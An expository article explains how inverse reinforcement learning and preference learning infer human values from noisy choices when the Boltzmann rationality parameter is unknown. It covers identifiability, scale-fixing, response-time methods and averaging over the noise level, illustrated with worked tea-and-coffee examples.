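# Inferring human values from behaviour when the human's rationality or noise level is unknown

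## How preferences are inferred from imperfect choices

A person who has both tea and coffee at home picks tea on eight mornings out of ten and coffee on the other two. Most onlookers would say that this person prefers tea, but it is harder to say how strongly. The person may like tea far better and have picked coffee by mistake while half asleep. Or the person may hardly mind which they drink. Even someone who chose by tossing a fair coin would pick tea at least eight times in about one ten-day stretch out of eighteen.

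Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out an agent's reward function, a numerical description of what the agent values, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of IRL to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, and its entry into AI to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. Preference learning, a closely related method, uses people's answers to direct questions about which of two things they like better, such as two drinks, robot movements or chatbot replies. Developers train large language models partly on such answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

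*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives two reasons to infer a person's reward function instead of just copying their behaviour. Sometimes the reward function is itself of interest, for example to a psychologist, or in a poker program that has to infer its opponent's goals. A reward function also still applies when circumstances change, whereas a record of past actions may not. A third reason is that copying behaviour reproduces its errors. If a hotel guest ordered coffee by mistake on two mornings in ten, a hotel that copied the guest's record would keep serving coffee that often.

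### States, actions and values

People often make choices in sequence, where one choice changes the situation in which they make the next. Such sequences are usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations a person can be in), actions (what the person can do there), probabilities for where each action leads, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action the person takes or the probabilities of the various actions. In IRL, the observer knows every part of the decision process except R. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the observer sometimes doesn't know the probabilities of where actions lead either.

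An action can be pleasant now and costly later, so its immediate reward is a poor guide to how good it is. The better measure is Q(s,a), the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (expected Q of the best action in the next state)

Suppose coffee gives a reward of 2 that morning but spoils the night's sleep, which lowers the next day's reward by 3, while tea gives a reward of 1 and has no after-effects. Everything else about the following days is the same either way, so it can be left out. With γ = 0.9, coffee has a Q of 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 and tea has a Q of 1. Tea is therefore the better action by 1.7, even though coffee has the higher immediate reward. In a one-off choice nothing follows, so Q is just the option's reward, which economists would call its utility. From here on, each morning counts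 as a one-off choice.

### Bayes' rule, and what one mistake does to it

Behaviour rarely points to a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir draw a small example with four states in which the same behaviour makes sense for a person who values the first state highly, or the second, or the third. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a more extreme case: a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's answer was to stop looking for one reward function and to give each candidate a probability, using Bayes' rule:

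P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

D is the record of choices, and R is a candidate for what the person values. P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before the observer has seen any choices, and P(R | D) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(D) is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. P(D | R) is the likelihood, which is how probable the record would be if the person valued R. Psychology enters only through the likelihood, because computing it requires some view of how people get from values to choices.

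The simplest view is that people always choose what is best for them. The principle of revealed preference in economics is a version of this view, and Cundy and Filan (2018) observe in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the first work on IRL adopted it without discussion. For the tea drinker, suppose there are three candidates with equal prior probability: tea is worth 1 more than coffee, the two are worth the same, or coffee is worth 1 more. A perfectly rational person always picks the better drink, and picks at random only between equals. The first cup of coffee therefore has probability zero under the first candidate. No number of later teas can raise that candidate's probability above zero, because the likelihood is a product and one factor is zero. The first cup of tea rules out the third candidate in the same way. Indifference is left with a posterior probability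 of 1, even though most people would read the record as a liking for tea.

If the observer assumes perfect rationality, a single mistake by a person who prefers tea rules out the truth. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this assumption generally turns each choice into a hard constraint that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every alternative. The observer can keep only the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints, and with real records there is often no useful one left. Ziebart and colleagues remark that this happens quite frequently, either because the behaviour was imperfect or because the observer's description of the situation left something out. Cundy and Filan note that people make choices they themselves admit were not the best, through lack of willpower or foresight, among other things.

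### The Boltzmann-rational model

The observer therefore needs a likelihood under which mistakes are improbable without being impossible. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, also known as the noisy-rational or softmax model:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s,b))

The sum runs over all the actions b available in state s. Better actions are exponentially more probable, and every action has some chance. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. It runs from 0, for choice at random, to infinity, for perfect choice. (Some papers write α or c for it, and some use its inverse, the temperature.)

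With two options A and B and nothing to follow, the formula becomes exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))). Dividing top and bottom by exp(βR(A)) gives the form in which it appears most often:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference in value matters, so adding 10 to the value of both drinks doesn't change how often a person picks each one. When A is worth 1 more than B, a person with β = 0 picks A half the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. The table also includes a smaller and a larger difference in value.

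| Probability of picking the better option | Difference 0.5 | Difference 1 | Difference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| β = 5 | 92% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

Let β be 1. On any morning, the probability of choosing tea is 73.1% if tea is worth 1 more than coffee, 50% if the drinks are equal, and 26.9% if coffee is worth 1 more. The likelihood of a particular sequence of eight teas and two coffees over the ten mornings is therefore 0.731⁸ × 0.269² ≈ 0.0059 under the first candidate, 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 under the second, and 0.269⁸ × 0.731² ≈ 0.000015 under the third. Because the priors were equal, the posterior probabilities are proportional to these likelihoods, which gives 85.6% that tea is better, 14.2% that the drinks are equal, and 0.2% that coffee is better. The two coffees lower the probability that tea is better but do not rule it out.

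These conclusions all assume that β = 1. With β = 0, each of the three candidates predicts tea half the time, so the observer learns nothing, however many mornings they watch. Other values of β give different answers, because a strong preference with frequent slips can produce the same record of choices as a weak preference with few.

The model also assumes that errors become rarer as more is at stake, as each row of the table after the first shows, and vanish in the limit. That seems right for a choice between a pleasant drink and a poisonous one, but less obviously right for a tired worker clicking through hundreds of comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They reasoned that a human rater has some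 constant chance of error however lopsided the pair, and assumed that one answer in ten was random, so the probability of picking the better clip never rises above 95%. Bajgar and colleagues list another alternative, in which the person behaves rationally apart from occasional deviations. All of these models treat errors as random. Systematic errors, such as short-sightedness, are a separate problem, for which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls noisy rationality insufficient.

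### Where the model came from

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the two-option formula to a 1928 paper by Zermelo about chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now named after them. In their version, each item i has a positive strength π_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Writing π_i as exp(βR(i)) gives the formula above.

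Seven years later, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same rule, for any number of options, from his choice axiom, which requires that removing options from a menu leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged. If a café customer orders juice 50% of the time, tea 40% and coffee 10%, then on a day without juice the customer should order tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%. Hamilton and colleagues give a short proof that choices obey this axiom exactly when each option has a positive number attached to it and people choose in proportion to those numbers. Any positive number can be written as an exponential, so the exponential form adds no further assumption about a single set of options. The substantive step is to interpret the exponent as β times the option's value to the person.

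Ramachandran and Amir introduced the model to IRL, replacing the value of a single item with Q. They assumed that the person tries to maximise reward and follows a policy that does not change with experience. The second assumption makes the choices independent given R, so the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the likelihoods of its actions. They described their version of β as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well.

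Ziebart and colleagues arrived at a similar formula a year later by a different argument. They wanted to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of GPS records, but many probability distributions over routes would have matched what the drivers did. They chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond that match. Under it, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, with no β in the formula. Because this formula applies to whole routes and Ramachandran and Amir's applies to single actions, the two can give different probabilities. If there are three equally good routes and two of them begin with the same turn, maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route on its own gets a half and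 the other two get a quarter each.

Later researchers have given reasons why human choices might follow this formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for "good enough" and whose choices fall short of the best by ε on average. Of all the ways of choosing that fit this description, the Boltzmann-rational one has the highest entropy, and a larger ε goes with a smaller β. Cundy and Filan cite Ortega and Braun, who derive the formula for someone who starts out indifferent between the actions and has limited energy for finding out which is best. In that derivation, β reflects the energy available. Neither derivation gives the value of β for an actual person.

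Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often either left β out or set it by hand to one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Christiano and colleagues left it out, which is the same as setting it to 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also presents the standard reward model for language models as a Bradley-Terry model without β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still describes a fixed constant as typical. In August 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reported that most current Bayesian IRL methods require the designer to specify β, and left inferring it to future work.

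### The noise level as a nuisance parameter

Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that the probability of the evidence depends on their version of β as well as on the reward function, but they treat β as "just a parameter" because this is simpler. The full likelihood, P(D | R, β), has two unknowns, and the observer wants to learn only the reward function R. Statisticians call β a nuisance parameter because it is unknown and affects the data but is not the quantity of interest.

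An observer who does not know β has three options. The first is to marginalise, averaging the likelihood over all values of β weighted by their prior probability p(β), so that P(D | R) = ∫ P(D | R, β) p(β) dβ. The second is to use a plug-in estimate, fitting a single value of β to data, perhaps to choices the person made in a practice task with a known reward function, and then treating that value as certain. The third is to assume a default value, often 1, without evidence.

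## What choices reveal when the noise level is unknown

Choices alone cannot show what β is. In the Boltzmann-rational formula, β always multiplies the value of an option, so the probability of each choice depends only on the product βR. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a strong preference with a lot of noise can produce the same choices as a weak preference with little noise. This is also true for sequences of choices, because doubling every reward doubles every Q.

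For the tea drinker, write Δ for the amount by which tea is worth more than coffee, and suppose that in the long run this person picks tea exactly 80% of the time. The two-option formula gives 0.8 = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), and solving it for the product gives

βΔ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If β = 1, tea is worth 1.39 more than coffee. If β = 5, it is worth only 0.28 more. A difference of 100 would fit the same choices equally well if β were about 0.014.

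Observing more mornings does not separate β from Δ. Eight teas in ten mornings give a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94% for the long-run rate, so βΔ could lie anywhere between about 0 and 2.8. After 800 teas in 1,000 mornings, the range for βΔ shrinks to between 1.23 and 1.54. The extra data narrow the estimate of the product, but the split between β and Δ still depends on what the observer assumed beforehand. In statistical terms, βΔ is identifiable, because unlimited data of this kind would determine it, but Δ is not.

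### What survives if the noise level is constant

Suppose the observer does not know β but knows it is positive and the same for every choice. The observer can still infer the order of the options, because the person picks the better option more than half the time. The observer can also infer the ratios between value differences. If the same person picks toast over porridge 60% of the time, then βΔ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 for that choice. Dividing the 1.39 for tea by 0.41 cancels β, so the preference for tea is about 3.4 times as strong as the preference for toast.

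Knowing rewards only up to a positive scale factor is enough for many purposes, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which plan has the highest expected reward. For example, a host who can offer either the preferred drink or the preferred food, but not both, should offer the tea, whatever the value of β.

This inference can go wrong when β differs between the choices. Suppose the person chooses drinks carefully and food in a rush, so that β is 2 for drinks and 0.5 for food. The same percentages now imply that tea is worth 0.69 more than coffee and toast is worth 0.81 more than porridge, so the host should have offered the toast.

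| Assumption about β | Tea minus coffee | Toast minus porridge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 1.39 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 5 for both | 0.28 | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| 2 for drinks, 0.5 for food | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

One remedy is to put both differences into a single choice. The host could offer a tray with tea and porridge or a tray with coffee and toast. If a tray's value is the sum of the values of its food and drink, the person will pick the second tray more than half the time, whatever β is for trays.

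### When the observer knows the whole policy

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far this reasoning applies to sequences of choices. They assume that the observer knows every probability in the person's policy, as an observer with unlimited data would, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the person can reach every state. In their basic case, the observer also knows the discount factor γ and the probabilities of where each action leads.

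Several reward functions can produce the same policy, a problem called partial identifiability. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, S′-redistribution, or both. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts an equivalent amount, after discounting, on the next step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a bonus of 9 for entering a café and a penalty of 10 on the next step cancel out, because the penalty is discounted to 9 at the moment of entering. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. If an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same effect as rewards of 5 and 5.

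Neither change affects how any two policies rank in that environment, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless there. It can cause harm in a new environment. For example, if rain becomes more probable, 10 and 0 are no longer equivalent to 5 and 5. A perfectly rational person is harder to learn from, because someone who never makes mistakes gives no evidence of how bad a mistake would be. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour reveals which policies are best but, outside very simple cases, not how the others rank.

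Under these conditions, assuming the wrong β is a mild error. If the true β is 5 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred rewards are five times too large, apart from the harmless changes just described, and every policy keeps its rank. This holds even if the true β depends on what the person values, as long as it is the same in every state. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only kind of mistake about behaviour under which the Boltzmann-rational model is still guaranteed to rank all policies correctly.

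A weaker guarantee, that the observer can find the best policies, holds in many more cases. It is enough that the person gives every action a nonzero probability and the best actions in each state the highest probability. This covers the person who rushes over food. The observer correctly infers that tea and toast are the better options, and goes wrong only in comparing how strong the two preferences are.

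Mistakes about the environment, by contrast, can make the inferred reward badly wrong even when they are small. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1. They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor γ rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. The same is true of a tiny error in the probabilities of where actions lead. Potential shaping shows why. A bonus of 900 for entering the café and a penalty of 1,000 on the next step cancel out at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.91, the penalty counts for 910 on entry, and the leftover 10 may outweigh everything the person cares about. These are worst-case results, so a small error in γ need not have such effects.

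People also may not discount by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. When people discount in this way, an observer who knows their complete policy generally still cannot identify the right optimal policy. An observer who must infer both the values and the planner (the process that turns values into behaviour) can determine even less, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved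 in 2018.

A separate problem is that an observer with a limited record of choices can only estimate the policy. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward function, an estimate with any error, however small, cannot rule out a badly wrong reward function. Their proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent about everything. If β = 1 and tea is worth only 0.01 more than coffee, the person picks tea 50.25% of the time, and an estimate of 49.75% would reverse the inferred preference. Telling 50.25% from 50% at the 95% confidence level takes about 150,000 choices. Skalse and Abate expect such near-indifference to be rare and suggest excluding very small reward functions from the start.

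### Fixing the scale

Since choices don't determine the scale, the observer has to fix it in some other way. The simplest is a convention. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes each option by a list of features and gives each feature a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose an observer of someone's drink choices finds that β times the weight is 3 for taste and 1 for low price. Since the weights must add up to 1, β is 4 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

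A convention does not supply missing information, though. Ge and colleagues show that when the observer does not choose which pairs are compared, the comparisons are often too uninformative to recover the weights efficiently, even if the person never errs. For example, if one drink in every pair is both tastier and cheaper, a perfectly rational person makes the same choices whatever positive weights they place on taste and low price. An observer who chooses the questions can offer a tastier drink against a cheaper one and adjust the price gap until the person's choice changes. Ge and colleagues prove that choosing the questions lets the observer recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise in the answers.

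Setting β to 1 is another convention. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study a planner who divides a task among several parties, such as a grid operator asking households to shift their electricity use. The planner learns each household's costs from its choices and then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. In a footnote, Landolt and colleagues give each household its own β, assume that the planner knows it, and set it to 1. This is harmless because the planner can divide out a known β. If the β values were unknown, setting them all to 1 could lead to the wrong plan, because the planner adds up costs across households. A change that costs a household £2 would look like a cost of £1 if its true β were 0.5, and the planner would ask too much of the households that answer most erratically.

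Money can also provide the missing scale. Suppose the host offers the tea drinker m pounds to take coffee, and the tea drinker values money in proportion to its amount. The probability of tea becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ − m))), which equals one half when m = Δ. If the person picks tea 80% of the time without a payment and 50% of the time when coffee comes with 50p, then tea is worth 50p more than coffee, and β is 1.39 / 0.5 ≈ 2.8 per pound. Calibration experiments use the same idea, since any task with a known reward allows a similar calculation. The estimate of β applies to other choices only if β is the same for them.

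### Choices between lotteries

Lotteries can be used to measure value differences without assuming that each extra dollar adds the same value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that people whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions act as if they were maximising expected utility. The scale can be set so that $0 has a utility of 0 and $100,000 has a utility of 1. If someone is then indifferent between $30,000 for certain and an 84% chance of $100,000, $30,000 has a utility of 0.84. An indifferent person picks each option half the time whatever β is, so the observer can find the point of indifference even if β changes from one question to the next.

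Finding such points takes many questions for each amount. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, instead fit the utility function u and the size of the errors together, from a mixed set of choices between lotteries. They add a random error with scale σ to the expected utility of each lottery, which leads to the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1/σ. They acknowledge in a footnote that choices do not separate u from σ, so they fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1. They then fit a single curve for βu, which starts at 0. Its height at the best outcome is the estimate of β, and dividing the curve by that height gives u. They also require the curve to rise, to flatten out as the amounts grow, and never to be steeper than a set limit. These requirements hold for a typical risk-averse person,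 but not for someone who enjoys gambling.

Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated person with a β of 0.1 who made up to 5,000 choices. When the method estimated σ, the error in βu fell towards zero as the choices accumulated. When they fixed σ at 1 or at 100, the error hardly changed. With σ fixed at 1, the error could not reach zero, because u runs from 0 to 1 and the estimate of βu for the best outcome was therefore forced to be 1, when the true value was 0.1. An observer may freely fix either the scale of the rewards or β, but fixing both assumes a particular noise level, which may be false.

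The simulated person was an extreme case. With a β of 0.1 and utilities between 0 and 1, they pick the best outcome over the worst only 52.5% of the time. They would give the same answer to a repeated question about half the time, whereas real people do so 75% to 85% of the time for risky choices, according to experiments cited by Chen and Liu. This much noise makes learning slow. In a test with 200 possible amounts of money and varied questions, the largest error in βu fell from 0.41 after 200 choices to 0.15 after 1,000. The estimate was still of little use, because the true βu never exceeds 0.1. Very consistent people cause the opposite problem, because if some utility function explains every answer, the estimate of β rises to whatever maximum the observer has set.

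### What response times add

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like the options almost equally. Decision times can therefore help to separate strong preferences from low noise. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people use decision times to judge how much others want something, for example when bargaining.

Psychologists usually describe the link with the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Ratcliff. While a person hesitates between tea and coffee, evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better drink at a rate v, with random fluctuations. The person decides when it reaches +a (for tea) or −a (for coffee). A stronger preference means a faster drift, and a more careful person has a larger a. If evidence is measured in units that give the fluctuations size 1, the probability of tea is 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)).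 This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with 2av in place of βΔ. If the drift equals the difference in value, β is 2a, so more careful people have a higher β.

Choices alone give only the product of a and v, but the average decision time T provides a second equation. The evidence travels an average distance of vT before the decision. It ends at +a with probability p and at −a otherwise, so its average end point is a(2p − 1). Setting the two equal and combining them with 2av = ln(p / (1 − p)) gives

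v² = (2p − 1) × ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2T)

Suppose the person who was careful about drinks and rushed over food took 8.7 seconds on average to choose a drink and 0.62 seconds to choose a food, not counting the time needed to see the options and point to one. With p = 0.8 for tea and p = 0.6 for toast, the formula gives a drift of 0.22 for the drinks and 0.26 for the food. The preference for toast is therefore stronger by a factor of about 1.17, which agrees with the last row of the table above. An observer who used only the choices and assumed a constant β would have got the order wrong. The value of a is four times as large for drinks as for food, matching the βs of 2 and 0.5.

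The drift may be proportional to the difference in value instead of equal to it, and some people may turn the same difference into evidence faster than others. So although response times separate caution from drift, they can't distinguish someone who cares more from someone who processes information faster. Comparisons within one person are therefore safer than comparisons between people.

Recent work on preference learning uses response times mainly to learn more from each answer. Choices are a poor measure of how strong a strong preference is, because nearly all of them go the same way. With β = 1, a value difference of 5 produces about 6.7 slips in 1,000 choices and a difference of 6 produces about 2.5, so an observer needs hundreds of answers to tell them apart. In the drift-diffusion model with a = ½, the average decision takes 16% less time for the larger difference. *Preference Learning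 with Response Time* (2025) extends this idea from linear models to neural-network reward models, using a training objective designed so that small errors in the estimated response times do not bias the learned rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also sets a = ½ for everyone, which is the same as assuming β = 1. It includes a proof that a model given only a new person's choices cannot adapt to every possible set of values. Adding response times removes this obstacle, because the average end point divided by the average time equals the drift. For the tea drinker, that is 0.3 / 0.216 ≈ 1.39.

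*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to recover the true average preference of people who want different things, using each rater's choice and response time together. Suppose 30% of raters value answer A above answer B by 5, and the other 70% value B above A by 1. On average A is better by 0.8, but with β = 1 the raters pick A only 48.6% of the time, so a single Boltzmann-rational model fitted to everyone's choices would favour B. Dividing the average end point by the average time also favours B, giving −0.07, because people with weak preferences take longer and so count for more.

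All these methods depend on the drift-diffusion model. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) makes much weaker assumptions. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between tea and coffee, and let D be how much better tea feels than coffee at the time. D varies randomly, and its average is the true difference in value. The person picks tea when D is positive and coffee when it is negative, and decides faster the further D is from zero. The distribution of D can have any shape, so without response times it would be impossible to infer even which drink is better. If D is +1 on 80% of mornings and −10 on the other 20%, the person mostly picks tea, but the average of D is −1.2, so coffee is the better drink.

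Under their theorem, the record does reveal the preference if, for every time limit t, the person is at least as likely to have picked tea within t seconds as coffee. Picking tea within t seconds means that D was above some level d, and picking coffee within t seconds means that D was below −d, so the condition requires P(D > d) ≥ P(D < −d) for every d. The average of D is the integral of P(D > d) − P(D < −d) over all positive d, so it cannot be negative, and tea is at least as good as coffee. In the example with the rare but strong pull towards coffee, the coffee choices are the fastest, so the condition fails and the observer can draw no conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that data from the standard random-utility and drift-diffusion models always meet the condition.

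If the variation is symmetric around the true difference, response times can even rank options that the person has never compared directly. Suppose the person chooses repeatedly between tea and water, and between coffee and water. They pick tea within 2 seconds in half of all tea–water choices, and coffee within 3 seconds in half of all coffee–water choices. Under symmetry, D exceeds its average half the time, so 2 and 3 seconds are the response times when D is at its average for each pair. A shorter time means a larger difference, so the person prefers tea to coffee. This works even if one comparison is noisier than the other, but the link between D and speed must be the same in both. If the person was in a hurry during the tea–water choices, an observer who didn't know this could get the ranking wrong.

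## Averaging over the unknown noise level

An observer who does not know β can marginalise over it, averaging over its plausible values. The observer then doesn't have to commit to a single value, but the result depends on how probable the observer considered each value beforehand.

### The marginal posterior

The derivation starts with both unknowns. By Bayes' rule, the joint probability of a reward function R and a rationality parameter β, given the record of choices D, is

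P(R, β | D) = P(D | R, β) × p(β | R) × P(R) / P(D)

The observer only wants to know about R. Since the person must have some β, the probability of R is the sum of its joint probabilities with every possible β, or the integral if β varies continuously. P(R) does not depend on β, so it comes out of the integral. P(D) is the same for every R, so a proportionality sign can replace it:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) ∫ P(D | R, β) p(β | R) dβ

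This is the marginal posterior of R. P(R) is the prior and P(D | R, β) is the likelihood, as before. The new term, p(β | R), is the probability of each noise level for a person who values R, before the observer has seen any choices. It determines each noise level's weight in the average.

Most researchers assume that β is independent of R, which turns p(β | R) into p(β). The observer would then learn nothing about how reliably someone chooses from knowing what they value. This seems reasonable for a choice between tea and coffee, but less so for chess, where people who care about winning have usually practised more. The formula allows for such a link, but the observer has to specify p(β | R).

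Even if R and β are independent in the prior, they are rarely independent in the posterior. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, inferred language models' preferences from their choices in games about shared resources. A player who contributes little to a common pot may care little about the others, or may care but fail to plan ahead. Because either explanation could account for the low contribution, evidence for one makes the other less likely.

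### Eight teas in ten mornings

For the person who chose tea on eight mornings and coffee on two, an observer might compare two hypotheses with equal prior probability, that tea is worth 1 more than coffee or that the person is indifferent. An indifferent person picks tea half the time whatever β is, so the likelihood of these choices under indifference is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098. If tea is worth 1 more, the likelihood is p⁸(1 − p)², where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)) is the probability of choosing tea. In this example, the observer considers four values of β equally probable.

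| β | Probability of tea | Likelihood if tea is worth 1 more | Ratio to indifference | Weight on β afterwards, if tea is worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.0032 | 3.3 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.0059 | 6.0 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0051 | 5.3 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.00004 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

An observer who had fixed β at 5 would conclude, by 23 to 1, that the person is indifferent. Someone with a β of 5 who preferred tea by 1 would pick coffee by mistake about once in 150 mornings, so they would almost never pick it twice in ten. The conclusion follows if β is 5, but the record is also strong evidence that, if the person does prefer tea by 1, their β is not 5.

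Averaging the four likelihoods gives 0.0036, which favours the preference by about 3.7 to 1. The value β = 5 contributes almost nothing to that mean. Each weight in the last column is the likelihood divided by the sum of all four, and these weights apply only if tea is worth 1 more. If the person is indifferent, the record contains no information about β, and each value keeps its original weight of 0.25. Combining the two cases gives β = 5 a probability of about 6%, nearly all of it from the case where the person is indifferent.

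The observer could instead plug in the β that fits best. If tea is worth 1 more, this β is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which predicts a tea rate of exactly 80%. The likelihood is then 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067, and the likelihood ratio favours the preference by 6.9 to 1. This overstates the evidence because the observer has used the same ten mornings both to choose β and to judge the preference. An average of likelihoods cannot exceed the largest of them, so plugging in the best-fitting β always supports the preference at least as strongly as averaging does.

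The problem is clearer with a record of five teas and five coffees. The best-fitting β is then 0, and a person with a β of 0 behaves just like an indifferent one, so the two candidates tie. No record could count against the preference, because the observer can always set β to 0 and match the likelihood of indifference. Averaging over the four β values in the table instead favours indifference by 3.8 to 1, as we would expect from an even split.

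Estimating β from separate data, such as a practice task with known rewards, avoids using the same data twice. Plugging in that estimate still treats it as certain, which matters most when the practice task was short. The difference between averaging over β and plugging in an estimate matters less as the record of choices grows. If someone chose tea on 800 of 1,000 mornings, both methods practically rule out indifference.

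### One noise level or many

The calculation above assumes that the person has a single unknown β, the same on all ten mornings. An observer might think instead that β changes from morning to morning, perhaps with how well the person slept. The integral then moves inside the product:

- one β for all choices: P(D | R) = ∫ [P(a₁ | R, β) × … × P(aₙ | R, β)] p(β) dβ
- a fresh β for each choice: P(D | R) = ∫ P(a₁ | R, β) p(β) dβ × … × ∫ P(aₙ | R, β) p(β) dβ

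Here a₁ to aₙ are the choices. If β is drawn afresh each morning from the same four values, a person who prefers tea by 1 picks it 80.7% of the time, the average of the four probabilities in the table. The likelihood of the record is 0.807⁸ × 0.193² ≈ 0.0067, which again favours the preference by about 6.9 to 1. This ratio matches the plug-in result only because 80.7% happens to be close to the observed 80%.

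| Treatment of β | Odds, preference to indifference | Probability of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 | 1 to 23 | 4% |
| Best-fitting value, 1.39 | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |
| One unknown β, averaged | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| Fresh β each morning, averaged | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |

The two kinds of averaging differ because, with a single β, the observer can use each choice to help predict the others. Suppose tea is worth 1 more than coffee and the eight teas came first. By the ninth morning, β = 5 has a weight of 67%, and the probability of a coffee is 5.7%. Once the person chooses coffee, lower values of β gain weight and the probability of another coffee rises to 18%. If β is instead drawn independently each morning, the probability of coffee stays at 19.3%, whatever the person chose before.

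If all ten choices had been tea, the order would reverse. The odds in favour of the preference would be about 325 to 1 with a single unknown β, but only 120 to 1 with a new β for each choice. Ten teas in a row are good evidence that the person is careful, but only if carefulness lasts from one morning to the next.

A single β is appropriate when one person does one kind of task under steady conditions. If the person's attention varies unpredictably between choices, or if different people with the same preferences each give one answer, the observer should use a separate β for each choice. Many records fall between these cases. For example, a worker may be alert in one session and tired in the next. The observer can then use one β per session, average the likelihood over β within each session, and multiply the results.

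### Sampling rewards and noise levels together

With two candidates and four values of β, the observer can calculate the sum by hand. But a Markov decision process with 100 states may need a separate reward for each state, and no table could list all the combinations of rewards. Researchers usually draw a large random sample from the posterior instead.

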